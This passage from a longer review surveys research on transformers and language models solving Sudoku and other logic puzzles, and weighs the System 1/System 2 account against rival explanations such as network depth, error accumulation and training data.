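In *Teaching Transformers to Solve Combinatorial Problems through Efficient Trial & Error*, Giannoulis, Pantis and Tzamos (2025) trained the same kind of network, with eight layers and 42 million parameters, on examples that include mistakes. Each move is one token, a three-digit number giving the row, column and digit, so 375 means a 5 in row 3, column 7. The examples use only the two simplest rules of inference. When neither applies, the solver guesses a digit and backtracks if the guess fails.

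The trained network solved 99% of randomly generated 9 by 9 puzzles without calling any tools. Giannoulis and colleagues also gave puzzles of this kind to five much larger language models, including o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, and none solved any. The small network uses the same basic design, so neither the design nor a lack of size explains why the larger models failed. They lacked the small network's practice in guessing and backtracking, and its convenient notation of one token per move.

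In a second method, Giannoulis and colleagues allowed only one guess per attempt and trained the network only on guesses that led to the solution. This method did even better than full backtracking. They think a network trained on examples with failed guesses also learns to produce failed guesses, since it learns to imitate its training examples.

However, random puzzles are much easier than Sudoku-Extreme. Giannoulis and colleagues found that the simple rules plus at most one well-chosen guess solve about 99.8% of random puzzles. The version of Helbling and colleagues' network that solved 33% of Sudoku-Extreme solved 99% of the puzzles from Shah's study.

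*Library of Layers (LoL)* (2026) has a similar limitation. It describes a transformer that chooses the order of its layers as it runs. After training on 20 million written solutions that used five strategies, including backtracking, the transformer solved close to 100% of its test puzzles. But those puzzles had 30 to 36 given digits, and all five strategies, even the simplest, could solve them. None of these three studies therefore shows an ordinary transformer solving the hardest Sudokus by writing out its steps. Large language models have come closest to that, using tens of thousands of tokens per puzzle.

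### New puzzles of the same size

A network that had only memorised its training puzzles would fail on Sudokus from another source. Karasawa and Ichikawa took a copy of the Hierarchical model trained on 1,000 puzzles from Sudoku-Extreme and tested it on the 100 handmade Nikoli Sudokus from Sakana AI. They checked that none of the Nikoli puzzles appears in Sudoku-Extreme. The model solved 98 of the 100.

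That is far above its 55% on Sudoku-Extreme, probably because the Nikoli puzzles require less search. The model needed an average of 3.3 rounds for the Nikoli puzzles it solved, compared with 5.6 in a sample from Sudoku-Extreme. Handmade puzzles can be hard for people because the next step is difficult to spot, but this seems to reduce the network's accuracy much less than a large number of possibilities does.

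Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 0% to 4% of the same puzzles without tools. The comparison is not quite fair, because Karasawa and Ichikawa limited each reply to 8,192 tokens, while the language models that did well on Sudoku-Extreme in October 2026 averaged 19,000 to 51,000. They also report turning on a thinking mode only for Gemini. When Gemini ran out of tokens on most puzzles, they removed its limit, and its score for whole grids rose from 0% to 2%. Gemini's failure is therefore better evidence than that of the Claude models. The comparison also sets three general-purpose models against a network trained only on Sudoku.

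### Other grid sizes and other rules

Freinschlag and colleagues trained the Hierarchical and Tiny models on 9 by 9 puzzles and tested them on other sizes. GPT-OSS-20B, an open language model from OpenAI, took the same tests without extra training.

| Model | 4 by 4 | 9 by 9 | 16 by 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical Reasoning Model | 0% | 63.5% | cannot run |
| Tiny Recursive Model | 0% | 71.9% | cannot run |
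| Symbol-equivariant model | 95.5% | 93.7% | 0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 100% | 21.7% | no usable answers |

GPT-OSS-20B came last on the 9 by 9 puzzles but first on the 4 by 4 ones, which are far easier for a person. Freinschlag and colleagues conclude that the Hierarchical and Tiny models had not learned the rules of Sudoku. These models had not learned the rules in their general form, but they may have fully learned the 9 by 9 rules as facts about particular positions. A smaller grid also has smaller boxes, and the models had no indication that the boxes had changed. The language model could use what it had learned about Sudokus of other sizes.

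The third model in the table is Freinschlag and colleagues' own. It treats all digits as interchangeable, so swapping every 3 and 7 in a puzzle swaps them in the answer and changes nothing else. The other two have to learn each digit separately, and they can't process a 16 by 16 grid because they have no representation for digits above 9. The new model could process larger grids but solved none of them. It filled 52% of the blank cells correctly at 16 by 16 and 31% at 25 by 25, both well above chance.

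Networks work better on new puzzle sizes when the input includes the rules. In Snowflake Sudoku, the puzzle made of hexagons, every layout is different, so Davis and colleagues gave their network a list of the groups each cell belongs to. After training on puzzles with six to eight hexagons, it solved 99.4% of those with nine or ten. But after training on four to six hexagons, it solved only half of the puzzles with ten and gave wrong answers to 31%. The contradiction score, which had made the network reliable on familiar sizes, no longer detected the network's mistakes.

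A design that isn't a transformer handles new combinations of rules better. In *The Lagrangian Brain*, He and Wu (2026) built a network that uses counts from 1,000 solved grids to find which digits never appear together. It found all 7,290 forbidden pairs, one for each digit in each of the 810 pairs of cells that share a row, column or box. As the network solves a puzzle, the penalty for each broken rule grows until some digit changes. It solved every test puzzle in Sudoku-Extreme, though 27 took longer than the planned limit. He and Wu then added separately learned rules for the two diagonals, and the network solved all 200 puzzles of a variant called X-Sudoku. However, it looks only for certain kinds of rule, which include Sudoku's.

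All these networks also need solved examples to learn from, while a language model can read a new rule in a sentence. This difference matters on the ARC-AGI benchmark, where each puzzle has its own rule that a solver must infer from a few examples. Davis and colleagues' network scored only about 36% on these puzzles, and searching longer did not help because the network could no longer distinguish promising positions from dead ends.

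## Do System 1 and System 2 explain the failures?

The two-system account accurately describes the errors some older language models made on trick questions, but it explains little about why models fail at logic puzzles. People who say that models have only System 1 may mean that the models err like a person relying on intuition, that their networks can't deliberate, or that this inability causes their failures. The first claim fitted GPT-3 but stopped fitting with ChatGPT. The second is roughly true of a single forward pass, and the third fits only some failures.

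### Questions with a tempting wrong answer

Hagendorff, Fabi and Kosinski (2023), in *Human-like intuitive behavior and reasoning biases emerged in large language models*, tested 455 people and ten OpenAI models, from GPT-1 to ChatGPT-4. They wrote 150 new questions so that no model could have memorised the answers. A third resembled the bat-and-ball problem, a third invited people to continue a series of matching numbers, and a third concerned growth. For example, if a colony of bats doubles every day and fills a cave in 60 days, it half-fills the cave after 59 days, not 30.

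The earliest models mostly gave evasive or senseless answers. Larger models understood the questions better and so gave the tempting wrong answer more often. The last column of the table contains all other wrong answers.

| Who answered | Correct | Tempting wrong answer | Other errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 38% | 55% | 7% |
| GPT-3 (davinci-003) | 5% | 80% | 15% |
| GPT-3, told to use algebra | 28% | 29% | 43% |
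| ChatGPT-3.5 | 59% | 15% | 26% |
| ChatGPT-4 | 96% | 0% | 4% |
| ChatGPT-4, told to give only the shortest answer | 88% | 10% | 2% |

GPT-3 answered intuitively even more often than people do, while ChatGPT-4 was far better than people at avoiding the traps. Questions with a false assumption gave a similar result. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, many people answer "two" and overlook that it was Noah. GPT-3 fell for 72% of 50 such questions, and ChatGPT-4 answered 88% correctly. Hagendorff and colleagues counted a model as falling for a question only if it gave the relevant fact correctly when asked separately.

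They argue that GPT-3's tempting answers can only come from a process like System 1, because language models lack the machinery to deliberate internally. They assume this lack, and one of their own experiments suggests it did not cause these errors. Before asking GPT-3 each new question, they showed it others of the same type with their solutions. Its accuracy rose from 0% to 78% after 30 examples on the bat-and-ball type, and from 12% to 92% after seven on the growth type. The examples added no layers to the network, so GPT-3 already had enough layers to work out the answers.

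The examples may have taught GPT-3 only a procedure, such as subtracting one from the number of days, but that is enough to answer these questions. The bat-and-ball type takes one subtraction and one halving, far fewer steps than a Sudoku.

Asking GPT-3 to use algebra reduced its tempting but wrong answers by 51 percentage points. Correct answers replaced fewer than half of these, and other mistakes replaced the rest. ChatGPT-4 hardly needed to write out its working, since it still got 88% right without doing so.

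### Biases that models don't share with people

In other tests, models and people had different biases. *Do LLMs Share Human-Like Biases?* examined judgements about two independent causes of one effect. Suppose a burglary or an earthquake can set off an alarm. If the alarm sounds and you learn that there was a burglary, an earthquake becomes less likely, because the burglary already explains the alarm. People typically adjust too little, and they also treat the two causes as related when they aren't. Most of the models made neither mistake and reasoned in a more rule-like way than people. *Do Large Language Models reason like us?*, a post on a Springer Nature site, also reports that models and people differ in their biases and in how they respond to strategic cues.

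*Rationality Check! Benchmarking the Rationality of Large Language Models* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) combined trick questions and bias tests with many other measures of rationality, and found that larger models generally scored higher. A fixed lack of System 2 does not easily explain intuitive errors that first increase with model size and then decrease.

There is some evidence that extra reasoning reduces bias in newer models. A nudge is a change in how someone presents a choice, such as preselecting one option. *AI agents are sensitive to nudges* found that higher reasoning effort made the strongest models less sensitive to nudges, but not immune. In the test with a preselected option, raising GPT-5's effort from minimal to low increased the cost almost 30-fold.

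Similar errors in people and language models can also have a simpler explanation than two systems. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) argues that both share pattern-matching mechanisms for everyday reasoning. If that is right, a model could make errors like a person's without lacking anything the person uses for such problems.

### Training a model to be intuitive or deliberate

Ziabari, Ghazizadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning on a Spectrum*, tried to produce both styles in the same models. They collected 2,000 questions based on ten well-known mental shortcuts, each with an intuitive answer and an analytical one. GPT-4o drafted the answers, and cognitive scientists checked all of them and revised about a fifth. The researchers then trained copies of two small models, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, to prefer one style over the other.

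The analytical copies did better at arithmetic, and the intuitive copies did better at common sense. The table shows some of the results for Llama with one of the two training methods.

| Test | Original Llama | Intuitive copy | Analytical copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| AddSub (simple word problems) | 82.5% | 80.8% | 89.9% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 78.5% | 77.0% | 79.4% |
| PIQA (everyday physical knowledge) | 83.2% | 83.9% | 81.2% |
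| StrategyQA (general-knowledge puzzles) | 67.6% | 68.2% | 60.9% |

Most of the differences are small, and the biggest one for common sense depends on the method. The analytical copy lost 6.7 points on StrategyQA with one method but only 0.2 with the other. Some of the common-sense answers counted as errors are also debatable. When asked what a kindergarten teacher does before nap time, the analytical copy chose "encourage quiet behavior" over the expected "tell a story".

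These results don't test whether models lack deliberation. Ziabari and colleagues made the two sets of training answers similar in length, averaging 82 and 84 tokens, and both copies could write out their reasoning when tested. The copies therefore differed in what they tended to write, not in whether they had space to reason.

Ziabari and colleagues also trained seven intermediate copies on mixtures of intuitive and analytical answers. Accuracy changed smoothly with the mixture, and they conclude that reasoning in language models lies on a spectrum rather than being split in two. But average accuracy would also change smoothly if each reply were purely intuitive or purely analytical and only the proportions changed. A model that gave half its answers in each style would score about halfway between the two extremes. Researchers would need to look at individual replies to tell these possibilities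 apart.

### Do models write more where people take longer?

If written reasoning is a kind of deliberation, models might write the most on problems that take people the longest. *The cost of thinking is similar between large reasoning models and humans* (De Varda, D'Elia and colleagues, 2025) compared people's response times with the length of DeepSeek-R1's chain of thought on the same problems. The problems covered seven types of task, including arithmetic, syllogisms and puzzles with coloured grids. The correlation averaged 0.57 within each type and was 0.97 across types, but the second figure is based on only seven averages. According to MIT News' *The cost of thinking*, arithmetic took both people and models the least effort and the coloured grids took the most.

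*Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (Hu and Wang, 2026) summarises three published criticisms of the study. Ivan Vankov and colleagues varied the reasoning effort of the open model GPT-OSS-120B and found almost no effect on accuracy in five of six tasks. They also noted that models write at length about 2 + 2, and suggested that this was a learned habit. Yueqing Hu argued that the written steps may not reflect the computation behind them. Marin Dujmović compared the match to that between a bird and a car, which can behave alike but work differently. De Varda and colleagues replied that the correlation is worth explaining even if the mechanisms differ.

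Hu and Wang then tested two GPT-OSS models on six of the tasks at three levels of effort. The amount the models wrote matched people's times about equally well at every level, which they take as evidence that the models learned this match in training. But the effort setting barely changed how much the models wrote, so the comparison was unlikely to show a difference. The arithmetic results are more informative, because a general habit of writing a lot would not produce them. In 47 of 48 comparisons, the models wrote more about the harder kind of sum, such as one with three numbers instead of two. Carrying a digit reliably slowed people down when the sums were in numerals but not when they were in words, and the length of the larger model's answers followed the same pattern.

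Training does seem to matter. Hu and Wang cite an earlier study by Hu's group in which models learned to imitate the written reasoning of other models. The imitators still wrote long chains, but their average correlation with people's times was 0.34, compared with 0.64 for the models they imitated.

*Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (Arthur, 2026) repeated the comparison with a task that has no formal rules. The 120 participants read the beginning and end of a short story and chose what had probably happened in between. In one story, Alec works at a Renaissance fair, and at the end "they had to make it seem like part of the act". The better explanation is that Alec's phone rang during a performance, not that he jumped up in front of everyone.

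Longer stories take longer to read, so Arthur removed the effect of length. For seven reasoning models, the remaining correlations between token counts and people's times ranged from 0.23 to 0.55, so token counts accounted for about 5% to 30% of the variation. The models also tended to fail where people did. People correctly answered 82.5% of the items that DeepSeek-R1 got right, but only 47.8% of those it got wrong. However, DeepSeek-V3, an ordinary model that Arthur asked to think step by step, also showed a correlation (0.20). R1's was 0.33, but the difference was too small to be reliable with 160 items.

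*Humans and AI respond similarly to task difficulty* (2025) found that people's response times and models' effort also rise together on dilemmas about moderating online content, but warns that this doesn't show that people and models reason the same way. It also doesn't show that there are two systems, because a single process that takes more steps on harder problems would produce the same correlations.

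Hu and Wang's results conflict with the popular labels of System 1 as fast and System 2 as slow. The judgements they class as intuitive took the most time and tokens, and arithmetic took the least. The intuitive items were short stories about causes, so reading them may account for much of the time. Still, anyone who inferred the system from the speed would have to call those judgements the most deliberate.

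### One network with and without room to work

If networks can't deliberate, there should be a limit on how many steps deep a model's deductions can go without writing anything down. In tests on small networks, adding layers helped much more than adding parameters, which supports such a limit. Large models also have a limit, but it isn't fixed. GPT-6 Astra combines more remembered facts at once than its predecessors, and even meaningless filler improves some models' answers.

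The claim that language models lack a System 2 is much harder to defend once a model can write out its intermediate steps. GPT-5.2 solved almost no pencil puzzles with reasoning turned off, but the same network solved over a quarter of them at its highest reasoning effort. The network must already have had everything it needed to solve those puzzles except a place to write.

A supporter of the account could reply that System 2 is the network together with the notes it writes. This resembles Frankish's theory that System 1 generates and sustains deliberate thought in people too. But then "only System 1" describes how a model is being used, which developers can change with a setting.

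The third claim, that a lack of deliberation causes the failures, predicts that giving a model room to work through a problem should help most on the puzzles with the longest deductions. In Apple's tests, it helped on medium-sized puzzles but not on the largest, where models scored zero with or without it. The claim also implies that making a grid easier to read should change little. Yet in *TopoBench*, a clearer text format removed most of Gemini 3 Flash's failures on the Bridges puzzles. Those failures came from reading the grid, which psychologists do not assign to System 2.

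### Does intelligence need two processes?

The most ambitious theoretical case for the account is Riedmiller's (2025) University of Amsterdam master's thesis, *Exploring the Computational Necessity of Dual Processes for Intelligence*. Riedmiller argues that neural networks correspond to System 1 and symbolic systems, which follow explicit rules, to System 2. The thesis defines intelligence by how well a system balances accuracy against the resources it uses. Riedmiller then examines what a reasoner can achieve with limited memory, time and training data, and concludes that intelligent behaviour requires both kinds of process.

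Riedmiller opens with an AI assistant that adds up a list of expenses. It gets the small sums right but gives 6 + 58 as 66. Riedmiller writes that a person might make the same mistake but, once told about it, could take more time and work out the sum properly. On this view, a model that has learned only patterns has no other method to use when a pattern fails.

Work on Sudoku gives some support to the idea of a division of labour. The Lattice Deduction Transformer pairs a network with an ordinary program, and ordinary language models score much higher with outside solvers.

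However, the argument depends on matching each system with one kind of technology. Things other than a symbolic program could provide the working memory and suppositional reasoning in Evans and Stanovich's definition. Small transformers have learned to guess and backtrack in their written output. Chain of thought also gives a model a chance to work through the sum a second time, which Riedmiller's assistant doesn't have.

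Even if every efficient reasoner needed two processes, a model could fail at a particular task for some reason other than lacking one of them. For example, it may have some kind of working memory and still lose track of a grid.

### Giving up as bounded rationality

*Not an Illusion but a Manifestation* (*Applied Sciences*, 2025) uses the two systems to explain why reasoning models wrote less on Apple's hardest puzzles. It attributes this to bounded rationality, the idea that a reasoner with limited resources does best to save them for problems it can solve. According to the article, System 1 is enough for easy puzzles, where deliberation is a waste, while deliberation helps on medium ones. On the hardest, it argues, the models reduce their effort because they are unlikely to succeed.

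The article compares this with experiments on people's pupils, which widen with mental effort. In a 1966 study by Daniel Kahneman and Jackson Beatty, people's pupils widened as they memorised longer strings of digits. According to the article, the effect peaked at six or seven digits and then declined. The models' token counts peaked at seven or eight disks in the Tower of Hanoi.

The article is a self-described hypothesis paper that proposes experiments but doesn't carry them out. One experiment would compare models' token counts with people's pupil size on the same problems, and another would test whether "rest" periods restore a model's performance.

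The similarity between the numbers means little, because solving the Tower of Hanoi with seven disks takes at least 127 moves, far more than the seven items in a seven-digit number. A model can also reread its earlier moves instead of having to remember them. The prediction about rest is odd too, since a language model doesn't tire. If a fresh start helped, it would probably be because the model no longer had a long, confused text in its context.

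Whether giving up was rational depends on how much work continuing would have taken and what it would have gained. On the largest *RELIC* problems, a systematic solution would have taken millions of steps, so guessing made sense. On the Tower of Hanoi with nine disks, the procedure was simple and the full answer needed less than a tenth of the token allowance. A model that stopped early gave up an attainable answer to save tokens that had no other use. It may have learned to stop during training, if long attempts at hard problems seldom earned a reward, but stopping would then be a habit rather than a sensible judgement about the puzzle.

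Models generally don't match their effort to the problem. The survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that they often write far too much about simple problems and too little about complex ones. Some keep reasoning even after a user tells them to answer directly or gives them the correct answer. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) tested whether models can work out what people believe and found that wrong answers clustered among the longest responses, most clearly on the hardest benchmark. In those cases, the models failed while writing more, not while withdrawing effort.

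### Do the written steps produce the answer?

A model's answer may not depend on the content of the steps in its chain of thought, even though the chain looks like deliberation. In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) tested this with small transformers they trained from scratch to find paths through 30 by 30 mazes. They chose mazes because a program can check every written step, which is nearly impossible for reasoning in ordinary English.

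The training examples came from A\*, a standard search algorithm. For each square *n* that it might visit, A\* calculates

*f*(*n*) = *g*(*n*) + *h*(*n*)

where *g*(*n*) is the number of moves from the start to that square and *h*(*n*) is an estimate of how many remain. The estimate is the distance to the goal along rows and columns, ignoring walls. A\* always continues from the square with the lowest total. The researchers wrote each of its steps as a short line of text, and a model learned to produce these lines and then the path.

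They trained other models on the same mazes and paths but paired each maze with the search record of a different one. These models did about as well as those trained on the right steps, and better on unfamiliar kinds of maze. Even models trained on the right steps often wrote invalid steps before a correct path. Reinforcement learning made more of the paths correct without making the steps more valid. The length of the steps had little to do with how much computation a maze required. *Performative Thinking?*, from the same research group, also calls the link between length and difficulty brittle.

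Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025) argue in *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* that researchers shouldn't describe a model's intermediate tokens as thinking. They point out that when a model writes "aha", the only difference in the next forward pass is one more token in the text, whereas a person who says it may have had a sudden insight. They don't deny that the intermediate tokens help, and they suggest that the tokens may act as a scaffold for reaching the solution, but they object to treating them as a readable record of how the model got there.

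The point about "aha" is weaker evidence than it may seem, because a written word can change what follows. Adding "Wait", for example, helped DeepSeek-V3 correct its own errors. Text that alters later steps serves partly as working memory, whether or not it reflects insight.

Large reasoning models provide evidence on both sides. Goodfire's *Reasoning Theater* used probes, small programs that read a model's likely answer from its internal activity, and found that models sometimes had their final answer while still writing out reasoning. How often this happened varied with task difficulty. Stopping the models early saved up to 68% of the tokens with little loss of accuracy. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) reports a study in which removing half the steps barely affected performance.

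However, Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026) found in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* that the written steps influence the answer, although models don't report this. In *TopoBench*, a wrong start in the written steps sharply lowered DeepSeek V3.2's solve rate on Bridges, which would be hard to explain if the model ignored those steps.

How much the steps matter probably depends on the problem. If a model can find the answer in a few forward passes, it can write almost anything between the question and the answer. Theory suggests that some longer problems need meaningful steps, because filler doesn't add depth and the model has to store its intermediate results somewhere. The maze experiment didn't separate these cases. A useful Sudoku version would train one model on the right deductions and another on deductions from other puzzles, then compare them on puzzles that need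 long chains of deduction.

Unreliable explanations don't distinguish models from people, either. Participants in Wason's card experiments chose cards for one reason and gave another. If a person can deliberate without being able to report it accurately, an inaccurate chain of thought doesn't show that a model can't deliberate.

### A label that fits every result

The account is difficult to refute because researchers can choose the label after seeing the result. When ChatGPT-4 wrote out its steps and answered correctly, Hagendorff and colleagues described this as resembling System 2. When it answered correctly without writing any steps, they credited well-developed System 1 intuitions. The *Applied Sciences* article likewise explains a wrong answer after little writing as System 2 disengaging. In Ziabari and colleagues' experiment, the label describes the style of the text, not how the model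 produced it.

Psychologists face the same problem, and some solve it by defining deliberation in a way they can check independently of the answer. For a language model, that would mean testing whether it stores intermediate results and uses them later, and whether it keeps the consequences of a guess separate from established facts. A model that passed would count as deliberating even if its answer were wrong.

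### Four explanations compared

The two-system account has three main alternatives: the network has too few layers for the deduction, small errors accumulate over many steps, and training didn't teach the model what the problem needs. For each explanation, the table gives a result that this explanation predicts and none of the others predicts on its own.

| Explanation | Distinctive prediction | What tests found |
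|---|---|---|
| Fixed depth | More layers help, but the same number of parameters in fewer, wider layers does not | A Sudoku network with 16 layers solved 99.7%, and one with four wider layers solved 61% |
| Accumulating error | A model that knows the procedure fails on a long task, and checking each step by vote prevents this | GPT-4.1 mini made over a million Tower of Hanoi moves without an error |
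| Training data | New names or better training examples change the score, though the logic and the network stay the same | GPT-4o fell from nearly perfect to near chance on a disguised Einstein puzzle |
| System 1 without System 2 | With less room to work, a model makes more of the tempting errors but not more of other kinds | ChatGPT-4's tempting errors rose from 0% to 10%, and its other errors did not rise |

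The last result is the best evidence for the two-system account, and it parallels psychologists' experiments that put people under time pressure. Lack of depth or accumulating error would predict more mistakes, but not specifically tempting ones. Still, the effect amounts to about 15 answers out of 150, and the same instruction made no reliable difference to ChatGPT-3.5's accuracy. Two of the rival explanations together could also account for the result, since a model without enough room to calculate might give the answer that its training text makes most likely.

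The three explanations are compatible. A small language model that has to fill in a hard Sudoku at once may have too few layers to solve it, while a reasoning model with plenty of room to work may start down a wrong path because its training included too little backtracking. Each explanation suggests a different remedy, such as more layers, a check after every step or better examples, and "add a System 2" could mean any of these.

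*How does Chain of Thought decompose complex tasks?* (2026) offers a more precise theory than the two-system account, with predictions that are easier to prove wrong. It treats a chain of thought as a way of splitting one large choice into a tree of smaller ones. It predicts that writing out steps helps when the tree has many branches at each point and hurts when it has few, and experiments on artificial tasks confirmed this. It also implies that the best length for a chain of thought gets shorter as models become larger and more capable. The two-system account predicts only that hard problems need more deliberation, and doesn't specify how much they need or when deliberation becomes harmful.

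The two-system account makes almost no distinctive predictions about Sudoku, which has no tempting wrong answer like the 10-cent ball in the bat-and-ball problem. Most of the wrong grids from October 2026 contained repeated digits, but a solver could repeat digits because it was hasty, lost track of the grid, or built on an early mistake.
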